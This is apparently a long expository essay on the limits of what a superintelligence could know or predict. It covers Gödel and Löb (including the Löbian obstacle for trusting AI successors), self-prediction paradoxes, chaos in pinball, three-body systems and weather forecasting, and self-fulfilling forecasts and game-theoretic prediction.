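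A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 shows how a stronger system can prove what a weaker one cannot. It concerns sequences that start with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with any exponents also written that way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. The next step rewrites that term using 3s, replaces them with 4s and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and reaches zero after a number of steps that has over 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches zero. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, cannot prove this. Goodstein's proof used stronger principles about infinite numbers.

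A superintelligence could likewise escape a particular gap by adopting a stronger axiom, and it might think of better ones than people have. But it would need a reason to believe that axiom, which it couldn't prove from the axioms it already accepted. For example, ordinary set theory does not settle whether all "projective" sets, a certain definable kind, have a well-defined size. Mathematicians have proved that they do by assuming that certain extremely large infinite numbers exist. Many set theorists find that assumption plausible, but it is more controversial than the principles Goodstein used.

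### Do humans escape?

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. He claimed that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that we can see is true. Roger Penrose made similar arguments in 1989 and 1994. If they are right, no computable superintelligence could match a human mathematician in every respect.

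The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that a mathematician can see only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and people cannot always tell. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems might not apply to a system Church had devised. Two of Church's students later proved that the system was inconsistent.

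This reply seems decisive against the claim that Gödel's theorem alone separates humans from machines, but it doesn't prove that human reasoning is computable. Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas. He said in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are equations whose solvability nobody can ever determine. He favoured the first option, for philosophical reasons that go beyond the theorems. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that he might be a computing machine but unable to find out which one.

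Even if Penrose were right about the mind, engineers who understood the incomputable physics he proposes might be able to build a machine that uses it.

### Trusting an equally strong successor

A reasoner that improves itself, or builds a better version of itself, has to judge conclusions it hasn't yet reached. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for the study of how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself.

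Suppose that an AI controls the gates of a dam, and opens a gate only if it has proved in F that the town below will stay dry. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. By its own standard, it must first prove that the successor's actions will keep the town dry. It knows that the successor acts only on proofs in F, so it needs the principle

if F proves A, then A is true

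for whatever safety claim A the successor may prove. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that F proves this principle for a given A only if F already proves A itself. The AI can therefore approve only actions that it could have proved safe without the principle. It would have to find those proofs in advance, which removes the reason for having a faster successor.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A" but does not prove A. Then adding "A is false" to F gives a consistent system. Because the new system also proves "if F proves A, then A", it proves that F does not prove A. That is equivalent to the new system's consistency, so the system proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

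Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of highly similar agents, which can then approve others like themselves. A builder can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker proof system than its own. But if the builder starts with a hundred systems, each able to prove that the next weaker one is reliable, every generation uses up one of them, and no trusted successor is left after at most a hundred generations.

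In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) shows a related result, that there can be no infinite chain of idealised agents in which each knows the code that generates the next one's knowledge and knows that all of that knowledge is true. Alexander gives each agent a level, an infinite generalisation of a whole number, based on which numbers of this kind the agent knows how to describe with a program. An agent that knows these two things about another has a strictly higher level, so levels fall along the chain, and they cannot fall forever. Alexander considers this evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines.

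That evidence is weak. The levels measure what an agent would know after unlimited time, so a successor could have a slightly lower level and still be a million times faster. The theorem also requires the builder to know that its successor is never wrong, whereas people choose doctors and computers with much less assurance.

### Trust without proof

A reasoner can avoid the Löbian obstacle by accepting high probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties over time. Logical inductors, the market-like reasoners described earlier, also come to approximately trust their own later prices.

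Small doubts can accumulate, however. If each generation had an independent 0.01% chance of introducing a serious mistake, the chance that 10,000 generations would all avoid one would be about 37%. Later generations would therefore have to keep looking for earlier mistakes. The evidence for trusting those later generations would also depend partly on the reasoner's existing methods, so the circular support discussed earlier would recur.

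Probabilities also create a self-reference problem. For example, a sentence could be true exactly if the reasoner gives it a probability below 50%. If the reasoner is certain that its own probability is 40%, it should conclude that the sentence is true and raise the probability to 100%. If it is certain that the figure is 60%, it should conclude that the sentence is false and lower the probability to zero. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a reasoner can remain consistent if it is slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. It gives the sentence a probability of exactly 50% and is certain that this probability is extremely close to 50%, but doesn't know which side of 50% it is on.

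Reflective oracles, an idea from 2015, use randomness in a similar way. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle reports whether a program will output 1 with a probability above or below a chosen threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program can query the oracle about itself, with a threshold of one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle then gives either answer with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half of the time. Neither answer is wrong, because the rules allow any answer when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

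Reflective oracles can help correct a flaw in AIXI, the ideal agent introduced at the start. AIXI rules out uncomputable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it rules out every world that contains an agent like itself. It also treats itself as separate from the world, receiving observations and sending out actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) emphasise in *Embedded Agency* that a real reasoner has to use models that fit inside the world they describe and to reason about itself as part of that world. A machine with a trillion bits of memory, for example, cannot store a separate record of every bit and have room for anything else.

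*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces AIXI's hypotheses about an environment with hypotheses about a whole universe, including the agent and the way it learns. The paper's ideal agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learns about itself partly by watching what it does. Its predictions converge to the correct probabilities if its list of hypotheses includes the true universe, a condition called a "grain of truth". The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a list that includes all computable universes and still meets this condition when the universe contains such agents.

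A reasoner with access to a reflective oracle can model itself without contradiction. No program can implement such an oracle exactly, so this result doesn't show that a physical machine could model itself equally well.

### Can a reasoner predict its own behaviour?

Suppose a machine has to print a forecast of whether a lamp will be on at noon, and the lamp is wired to do the opposite of what the machine prints. More intelligence can't make the printed forecast correct. A second machine that isn't connected to the lamp can predict it by reading the first machine's forecast. The first machine can also predict the lamp if it prints one answer and keeps the opposite one in a part of its memory that the wire doesn't reach.

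The problem disappears if the lamp responds less abruptly to the forecast. If the machine prints a probability p and the lamp then lights up with probability 1 − p, the machine can print 50% and be exactly right. More generally, if the chance of an event changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one forecast that equals the chance it produces. A forecaster can therefore often predict events accurately even when its forecasts influence them, as long as it takes that influence into account.

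In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even in a world with deterministic laws, a calculating machine could not completely predict its own future. It would need an up-to-date description of itself, but storing the description changes the machine, and so does every correction. If it tried to simulate all its own steps, it would also have to simulate its simulation, so it could not finish predicting events before they happened. This argument excludes only complete self-prediction, since a machine that always switches itself off at midnight can correctly predict that it will do so. The argument also doesn't show that the machine's future is undetermined, because a larger machine outside it might predict everything it does.

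*Dual Computational Horizons* argues that an agent cannot in general work out its own prediction horizon, but it gives only proof sketches, and these are about arbitrary environments. For a particular system in which errors grow at a known rate, the preprint's formula gives an estimate of the horizon.

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay concluded in 1960 that no prediction of a choice is binding on the person choosing, even if an observer who keeps quiet can predict the choice with certainty. Suppose a scientist works out from the complete state of someone's brain that they will choose tea. If the person comes to believe this, their brain is no longer in the state on which the scientist based the prediction. The scientist could try to find a prediction that will come true if the person believes it. But if the person rejects that prediction, their brain will be in yet another state,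 and the prediction may be false.

David Wolpert proved limits that don't depend on computation. They apply to "inference devices", which include anything physical that can be set up to answer questions, whether by calculation, observation or memory. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that the limits cover control as well as knowledge, including a device's control of itself.

In the simplest of Wolpert's results, a device is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Another result shows that at most one of two devices can infer the other's answers, however powerful they are, if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other. If both could, we could set the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which is a contradiction.

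These arguments differ in whether it would help to keep the forecast private:

| Argument | What it rules out | Does privacy help? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp | A correct forecast that the wire can read | Yes |
| Popper | A complete forecast of one's own future | No |
| MacKay | A forecast of a choice that the chooser would be wrong to reject | Yes, if the chooser never learns of it |
| Wolpert, one device | A device that can always infer its own answer | No |
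| Wolpert, two devices | Two independently adjustable devices that can each infer the other's answers | No |

The lamp example and MacKay's argument don't rule out prediction by an outside observer who keeps the prediction secret. A reasoner predicting its own choice doesn't have that option, because it knows what it has predicted. Someone who has resolved to do the opposite of whatever they expect themselves to do will, like the lamp, make the prediction false if they keep that resolution. Most people have made no such resolution, so they can expect to order tea and then order it.

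Prediction is also of limited use to a reasoner that is still making a choice. The reasoner may be able to find out what it will choose only by weighing the options, and when it finishes, it has already chosen. A superintelligence could weigh the options faster, but it still might not be able to know its choice before making it.

### Truths that nobody can know

In 1963 the philosopher Frederic Fitch published an argument that if there is any truth that nobody ever knows, there is also one that nobody can know. Suppose that a tree had an even number of leaves at noon on a certain day in 1700, and that nobody ever finds this out. The argument then runs as follows:

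1. "The number was even" is true, and nobody ever knows it.
2. So the combined statement "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" is true.
3. Suppose that somebody knows this combined statement.
4. Whoever knows a combined statement knows both parts, so this person knows that the number was even.
5. Whatever anyone knows is true, so the second part is true, and nobody ever knows that the number was even.
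6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so nobody can know the combined statement, although it is true.

The argument applies to any collection of reasoners, including humans and superintelligences together, that leaves at least one truth undiscovered. It relies only on the two assumptions about knowledge in lines 4 and 5.

Fitch's argument has little practical importance, because it doesn't show that the number of leaves is unknowable. If a superintelligence discovered the number from some surviving trace, the combined statement would no longer be true. A truth that one reasoner cannot know may also be knowable by another. I cannot know "the number was even, and I never know it", but someone else can know this about me. Some philosophers, such as Neil Tennant, respond by claiming only that we can know every truth that we could know without contradiction. Fitch's argument does not refute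 that claim, but the missing evidence discussed earlier makes it doubtful.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, derived another limit from the finite precision of all observation. Suppose someone looking at a distant tree, 600 centimetres tall, cannot distinguish heights that differ by only one centimetre. For every number n, this person knows that if the tree is n + 1 centimetres tall, they don't know that it isn't n centimetres tall.

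They can see that the tree isn't 100 centimetres tall. Suppose that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. The person then knows that they know the height isn't 100. But if the tree were 101 centimetres tall, they wouldn't know that it isn't 100, so they can infer that it isn't 101 either. In the same way they can rule out 102, then 103, and eventually 600. Since the tree is 600 centimetres tall, they would know something false, which is impossible. Williamson concludes that the supposition is wrong. At some step the person knows that the tree isn't a certain height without being in a position to know that they know it.

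A superintelligence with a laser could replace the centimetre with a thousandth of a millimetre. The argument would then need 5 million steps instead of 500, but would otherwise be the same.

Better instruments make the problem smaller. Suppose the person with the one-centimetre margin wants to know that a tree is shorter than 700 centimetres. To know this, they need its true height to be below 699. To know that they know it, they need it to be below 698, and ten such levels require a height below 690. For the superintelligence, ten levels require a height only a hundredth of a millimetre below 700 centimetres. By the test from the first section, the gap's existence is a structural limit, while its size is a resource limit.

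One can reject the argument's assumptions that the person draws every relevant conclusion, that knowledge always requires such a margin, and that the person knows their own margin at every step. Some philosophers reject the margin requirement to keep the principle that knowing something implies knowing that one knows it. A reasoner that works with probabilities may care little about either side's definition of knowledge. It can be 99.9% confident about the height, though it may still be slightly wrong about how reliable its measurements are.

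### Are these truths merely contrived?

Hardly anyone needs to know what the program D does, or whether a Fitch sentence about leaves is true. Fitch's argument does largely concern questions invented to be unanswerable, but the other limits are much less confined to such questions.

Some unprovable statements are ordinary mathematics. Peano arithmetic, for example, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Other unprovable statements are claims that an equation has no whole-number solutions. This is easy to check for x² + y² = 3, but any system that meets Gödel's conditions and proves only true statements of arithmetic will be unable to prove it for some equations that have no such solutions. Machine learning has comparable cases. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a proof that no program can decide in general whether a learning algorithm will never fit a given dataset, however long it trains.

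Mathematicians rarely encounter such gaps in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard set theory is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, and logicians dispute how natural even the best-known unprovable statements are. But people tend to pursue questions they have some hope of answering, so a superintelligence that explored much more of mathematics could encounter gaps more often.

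A reasoner would also have a practical reason to care whether its own axioms are consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that a dangerous action is safe. It can look for contradictions, and each failed search is some evidence that there are none. It can also prove consistency in a stronger system, but any contradiction in its own axioms would carry over to that system, so a reasoner that doubted its axioms would learn little from the proof.

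The Löbian obstacle concerns whether to hand over control, the question with the most at stake. It prevents the dam's AI from proving that whatever its equally strong successor proves is true, but not from proving particular facts about the gates. The AI could send all of the successor's commands through a small program that never lets the water rise above a certain level. The AI would then have to prove only that the program works and that the successor cannot bypass it.

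## Chaos and the limits of physical prediction

The AI that controls the dam's gates also needs to know how much rain is coming. Even if it knew the laws of air and water exactly and had unlimited computing power, it might be unable to say whether it will rain on a particular day next month, because the atmosphere is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. (The system has to stay within bounds. The gap between two savings accounts also grows exponentially, but compound interest isn't chaotic.)

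A system can be chaotic without any randomness. One example is the sequence produced by repeatedly squaring a number and subtracting 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the results are −1.65, then about 0.82, then about −1.22, and they keep jumping around without settling into a pattern. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) compares this sequence with one that starts 10⁻¹⁰ higher. The two agree closely at first, but after 49 steps they differ by more than 50%.

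### The prediction horizon

If errors grow at a steady rate λ, an initial error δ becomes, after time t,

δ × e^(λt)

Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerable size Δ. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time T for which it stays useful:

T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast small errors grow in a chaotic system. The prediction horizon, T, is the time it takes for the initial error in a forecast to grow to Δ, the typical spread of the system's states. After T, the forecast is no more accurate than a guess from long-run averages.

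Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely always extends the horizon by the same amount, about 6.9/λ, however good the instruments already were. We lose one decimal digit of accuracy each time the error grows tenfold, so measuring one more digit extends the horizon only by the time that growth takes. In the sequence above, making the starting error a million times smaller extends the horizon from 49 steps to 74.

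How much this matters depends on how fast errors grow:

| System | Time for an error to grow tenfold | Gain from measuring 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| The number sequence | About 4 steps | About 12 steps |
| A pinball among three disks | 1.4 bounces | 4.3 bounces |
| The planets' orbits | About 12 million years | About 35 million years |

The last row uses a Lyapunov time (1/λ) of five million years for the solar system, as cited in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020). Chaos therefore doesn't stop astronomers from predicting where the planets will be in a thousand years.

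### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger analysed a game of pinball for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In the game, a ball rolls without friction among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose that two launches differ only by a tiny sideways shift s. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in directions that differ by at least s/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so after crossing the gap to the next disk the two paths are at least

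2L/R × s = 5s

apart. Every further bounce multiplies the error by at least five again. If the first shift is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. One ball could then hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely. Launching the ball a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces.

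Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, but this puts the quantum limit too low. He argues that nobody can fix the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would then make its velocity too uncertain. However, the principle restricts position and momentum together, and momentum is mass times velocity, so a heavy object can have a very precise position and a very precise velocity at once. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between the two leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres when the ball reaches the first disk. If errors grow at Heninger's rate, that would allow about 22 bounces. Gravitational-wave detectors already register movements smaller than 10⁻¹⁷ metres in 40-kilogram mirrors.

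Twelve bounces is therefore a practical limit. Better engineering could raise it a little, but vibration and heat would probably stop anyone from getting near 22. No instrument can get around the quantum limit, beyond which a quantum calculation gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as David Bohm's, hold that the ball has an exact position all along, but they also imply that nobody can find out enough about it to predict any better. In a world where quantum mechanics holds, this limit is structural for every reasoner, including a superintelligence.

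### Three falling black holes

Three bodies that attract one another by gravity can be far more sensitive than a pinball. Boekholt and colleagues simulated 1,212 cases in which three equal masses start at rest and fall together. The masses usually swing around one another until one escapes. Newton's laws work the same backwards in time, so one can check a simulation by running it to the end and then in reverse. If the masses do not return to where they started, rounding errors have grown too large to trust the result.

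About half of the cases failed this test at roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Boekholt and colleagues then increased the accuracy step by step, to about 70 decimal places. Each additional decimal place reduced the share of failures by only about 6.5%, because a few cases are enormously more sensitive than the rest. The average simulation took seven hours and the longest took a month.

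Boekholt and colleagues applied this result to three black holes, each with the mass of a million suns and about a parsec (3.3 light years, or about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths) from the others. The Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect present theories of space and gravity to fail, and *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) holds that shorter distances have no physical meaning. Up to 5% of such triples would need a starting position specified more finely than the Planck length, so Boekholt's team calls them "fundamentally unpredictable".

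That conclusion doesn't depend on speculation about the Planck length. The black holes would take roughly 10,000 years to fall together, and over that time ordinary quantum mechanics makes their positions uncertain by about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ metres, more than 100,000 Planck lengths. In practice, the pull of a passing star would ruin the forecast much sooner. The 5% figure applies only to triples with no overall rotation, which are a special case.

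Even here, much remains predictable. The crudest and most accurate simulations produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of how long the triples lasted, although individual triples often behaved quite differently. According to *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024), some starting positions lie in regular regions, where a tiny shift doesn't change the outcome. These regions keep appearing at every scale, even below the Planck length. A superintelligence could identify the predictable triples and forecast only those.

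### Is there a two-week limit on weather forecasts?

Weather may be harder to predict than the horizon formula suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms, and then spread to the large ones. If doubling the resolution of all weather instruments added five days to the forecast, and each further doubling added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed ten days, however much the instruments improved. Meteorologists call this kind of limit the "real" butterfly effect. The horizon formula has no ceiling, although each improvement adds only a little.

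Weather is usually estimated to be predictable about two weeks ahead at most. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later simulations gave similar or slightly longer limits. In a 2019 study, reducing the errors in today's starting conditions tenfold extended useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics. Other simulations put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. All of these figures come from models of the atmosphere, so the two-week limit is conjectured rather than proven, as the first section defines those terms.

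Vonich and Hakim tested it with GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind that forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps. They used 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and took the starting state from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. Then they did the following for each one:

1. Run a forecast and compare it with what the weather actually did.
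2. Calculate how each number in the starting state contributed to the error.
3. Adjust those numbers slightly to reduce the error, and run the forecast again.
4. Repeat this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

The adjustments reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in such reconstructions, so the adjusted states were not obviously unrealistic. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days. These forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

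### What choosing the start after the event can show

Vonich and Hakim used the weather of the following weeks to choose each starting state, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. They acknowledge this and leave open whether anyone could find such states in advance. Similarly, someone who had watched a pinball's path could adjust the launch in a simulation until the simulated path matched. Chaos even helps with this, because small adjustments have large effects later.

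The result seems to conflict with Lorenz's argument, though not with the ordinary horizon formula, under which a good starting state should exist because the true state would be one. GraphCast's grid points are about 110 kilometres apart, so it does not represent individual clouds. If missing cloud-scale details ruin every forecast within two weeks, no choice of the large-scale starting state should have kept GraphCast accurate for four. Vonich and Hakim infer that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

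The adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes instead of correcting the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted states into another model, Pangu-Weather, the average error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. According to the abstract of a news article by Voosen (2025), *30 day forecast*, experts cautioned that the adjusted states may not be the true ones.

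Vonich and Hakim (2026) have since tested this explanation in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast, separately for each of 36 dates. Over ten days, adjusting the starting state reduced the model's error measure by 79%, and adjusting the model reduced it by 76%. The model adjustments were small corrections added to GraphCast's roughly 37 million original parameters, which stayed fixed. A correction with just 1,536 adjustable numbers reduced the tenth-day error by 71%. Researchers therefore can't tell from a better fit to past weather whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

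They then allowed changes to the starting state only if the changes improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. These changes reduced the error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79% and 14% without the restriction. So some of the correction seems to be real, or at least not specific to one model. But Vonich and Hakim are now unsure of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result, because they can't tell how much of the improvement is genuine correction and how much is overfitting.

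GraphCast may also be less sensitive than the atmosphere to small changes in starting conditions. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that AI weather models lack the real butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. They compared the official versions of Pangu-Weather, which use time steps of different lengths. With 24-hour steps, the smallest errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, as in physics-based models, and forecasts were useful for only two days.

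They found the same pattern in a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. When an AI model learned from the slow variables alone, its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the full system. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors they spread. AI models can even "forecast" the past, which should be practically impossible for the real atmosphere because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier states. A model trained to do this made useful forecasts up to 6.5 days back.

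These results explain why an AI model can forecast the weather extremely well yet be a poor guide to the limits of forecasting. They don't fully answer Vonich and Hakim, whose adjusted forecasts followed the real atmosphere rather than a second run of GraphCast. A convincing test would have to find good starting states without using later weather, and nobody has reported such a test. Until someone does, about two weeks remains the better-supported estimate of the limit for day-by-day forecasts. A superintelligence might show that the limit is 30 days, but even Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts lost all their advantage by about day 37.

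### Does a limit on prediction limit what a superintelligence can do?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. They argue that if a task requires detailed forecasts of a chaotic system, the limit on performance is low, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts chess, at which computers far surpass people, with pinball, in which nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

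*Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes much further. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict and plan, and concludes that superintelligent machines may be "only minimally, if at all," more capable than people. There are good reasons to accept the limits Heninger and Johnson place on particular forecasts but reject this conclusion.

Forecasts of averages and probabilities often remain accurate when detailed ones fail. Nobody can predict the number sequence's value after 1,000 steps, but it will certainly be between −2 and 2. Weather forecasters likewise try to predict whether a whole week, several weeks ahead, will be wetter or warmer than usual. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. On several measures, it predicted weeks five and six better than the leading physics-based system, from the European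 weather centre ECMWF.

Heninger and Johnson accept this point for simple chaotic systems, but note that in others the statistics are unpredictable too. For example, a marble might rattle around chaotically before dropping into one of two bowls. Its long-run average position depends on the bowl, so nobody can predict that average without predicting which bowl it lands in. They suggest a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, but could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

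An agent can also choose plans that don't need the forecast. Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that people deal with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. The dam's AI doesn't have to predict next month's rainfall if it keeps the reservoir low enough to absorb the heaviest plausible storm. Water released for a storm that never comes is wasted, though, and better forecasts would reduce that waste. Similarly, AI Impacts describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it safely, so they rarely need to predict what happens among the disks.

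Steering is another alternative to forecasting. Suppose a machine could measure the pinball after every bounce and nudge it back to within 0.1 millimetres of its course. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the machine would correct it again. It could keep the ball on course for thousands of bounces, even though it could never have predicted a thousand bounces from the launch. One commenter described chaotic systems as "steerable" because a weak push at the right moment can have a large effect.

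This works only as long as the measurements and nudges continue. If the machine lost contact with the ball, its influence would become unpredictable within a few bounces. Steering the weather would be much harder because it has far more interacting parts and would require sensors and nudges in many places. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* notes that people can already influence weather slightly by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require adjusting the inputs daily.

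A limit on one skill is also weak evidence of an agent's overall advantage. Another commenter imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion exceptionally capable people, each thinking a hundred times faster than a human. It could not forecast next month's weather day by day, but it would be far ahead of humanity in engineering, mathematics and much else. Humans likewise learned to fly and to cure infections without first learning to predict chaotic systems in detail.

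Small advantages in prediction can also matter. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* itself points out that a machine that could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading. It also estimates that a chess player who found a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. AI Impacts draws a more cautious conclusion than that paper. It expects chaos to narrow the gap between people and a superintelligence on some tasks, but thinks people assisted by narrow AI systems would be unlikely to compete with one effectively.

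Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence could not foresee every response. Commenters replied that manipulators already succeed without such detailed forecasts. But a person, unlike a pinball, can notice the steering and resist it.

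## Predicting and agreeing with other reasoners

Unlike a storm, people can react to a forecast about themselves, and they often change their plans. If they believe the forecast, their reaction can make it false (a self-defeating forecast) or true (a self-fulfilling one). Depositors who hear that their bank will fail may bring it down by rushing to withdraw their money. Commuters who hear that a road will be congested may take other routes and leave it clear. They make the forecast wrong, as the lamp described earlier was wired to do, though they only want to get to work on time.

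### The traffic jam that did not happen

Suppose that 6,000 drivers want to cross a bridge tomorrow, and that a jam forms if more than 5,200 do. The radio announces how many cars to expect. For every two cars above 4,000 in the forecast, one driver stays at home, so the number who cross is

6,000 − ½ × (forecast − 4,000)

If the radio forecasts 6,000 cars on the bridge, only 5,000 come and there is no jam. If it forecasts 5,000 and a clear road, 5,500 come and the bridge jams. A forecaster limited to these two forecasts would be wrong either way. But if the radio forecasts 5,333, then 667 drivers stay at home and the forecast is correct, even though everyone heard it.

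Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Suppose the forecast is of a single quantity, which has a lowest and a highest possible value and changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of the lowest value can't be too high, and a forecast of the highest can't be too low, so the error must be zero for some forecast in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to several quantities.

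Finding the right forecast is harder than proving that it exists. A forecaster who knew nothing about the drivers could announce each day's count as the next day's forecast. Starting from a forecast of 6,000, the counts would be 5,000, 5,500, 5,250 and so on, approaching 5,333. But if three drivers stayed at home for every two cars forecast above 4,000, the correct forecast would be 4,800, and this method's forecasts would swing further from it each day. A superintelligence with a good model of the drivers could calculate the answer at once, so this part of the problem is a resource limit.

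Greater intelligence helps a forecaster less when any of several forecasts would come true if announced. If depositors will believe whatever they hear about their bank, it may survive if the forecaster predicts survival and fail if the forecaster predicts failure, so choosing a forecast also means choosing the outcome.

There may also be no correct public forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. One possible cause is that a forecast reveals information. Suppose wheat would cost the same in wet and dry years if traders knew which was coming, but different amounts if they didn't. If a forecaster who knew the weather announced a different price for each kind of year, traders would infer the weather and the prices would turn out the same.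 If she announced the same price for both, traders would learn nothing and the prices would differ.

### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

In these examples only one side makes forecasts. Prediction becomes harder when each side tries to predict the other. In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin heads up or tails up. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they don't. If every win is worth the same, the best each can do is to choose at random with equal probability. Neither can then predict the other's next coin, but both know the probabilities.

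Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, replace the equal stakes with snacks. The loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell. Each player knows only their own tastes, and they play once a day. Suppose B values the outcomes like this:

| | A plays heads | A plays tails |
|---|---|---|
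| B plays heads | −2 (buys an ice cream) | +3 (wins chips) |
| B plays tails | +2 (wins a coke) | −4 (buys a milkshake) |

B is indifferent between heads and tails only if she thinks the chance that A will play heads is exactly 7/11. At 63%, heads is slightly better for her, and at 64%, tails is. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when indifferent. After any number of days, only finitely many sequences of play are possible, so B's forecast can take only finitely many values. If her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that one of those values makes her exactly indifferent is zero.

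B will therefore almost certainly play one side of the coin rather than randomize, and so will A. But then they can't both be predicting well, because one of them must lose, and the loser would have played the opposite side if it had foreseen the other's move.

This simple argument assumes that the players care only about the next game. Foster and Young prove that the problem remains when players also care about later games. If both predicted well, neither could expect to win more than a tiny amount over time, so both would have to keep choosing at random for many days in a row. That again requires tastes with zero probability.

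*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* proves a theorem about two-player games in which one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their options. The players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from observed actions. With probability one, at least one of them never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero. The theorem holds for any priors and any method of learning. The errors need not occur in every round, and the published abstract claims only that substantial errors occur a positive fraction of the time.

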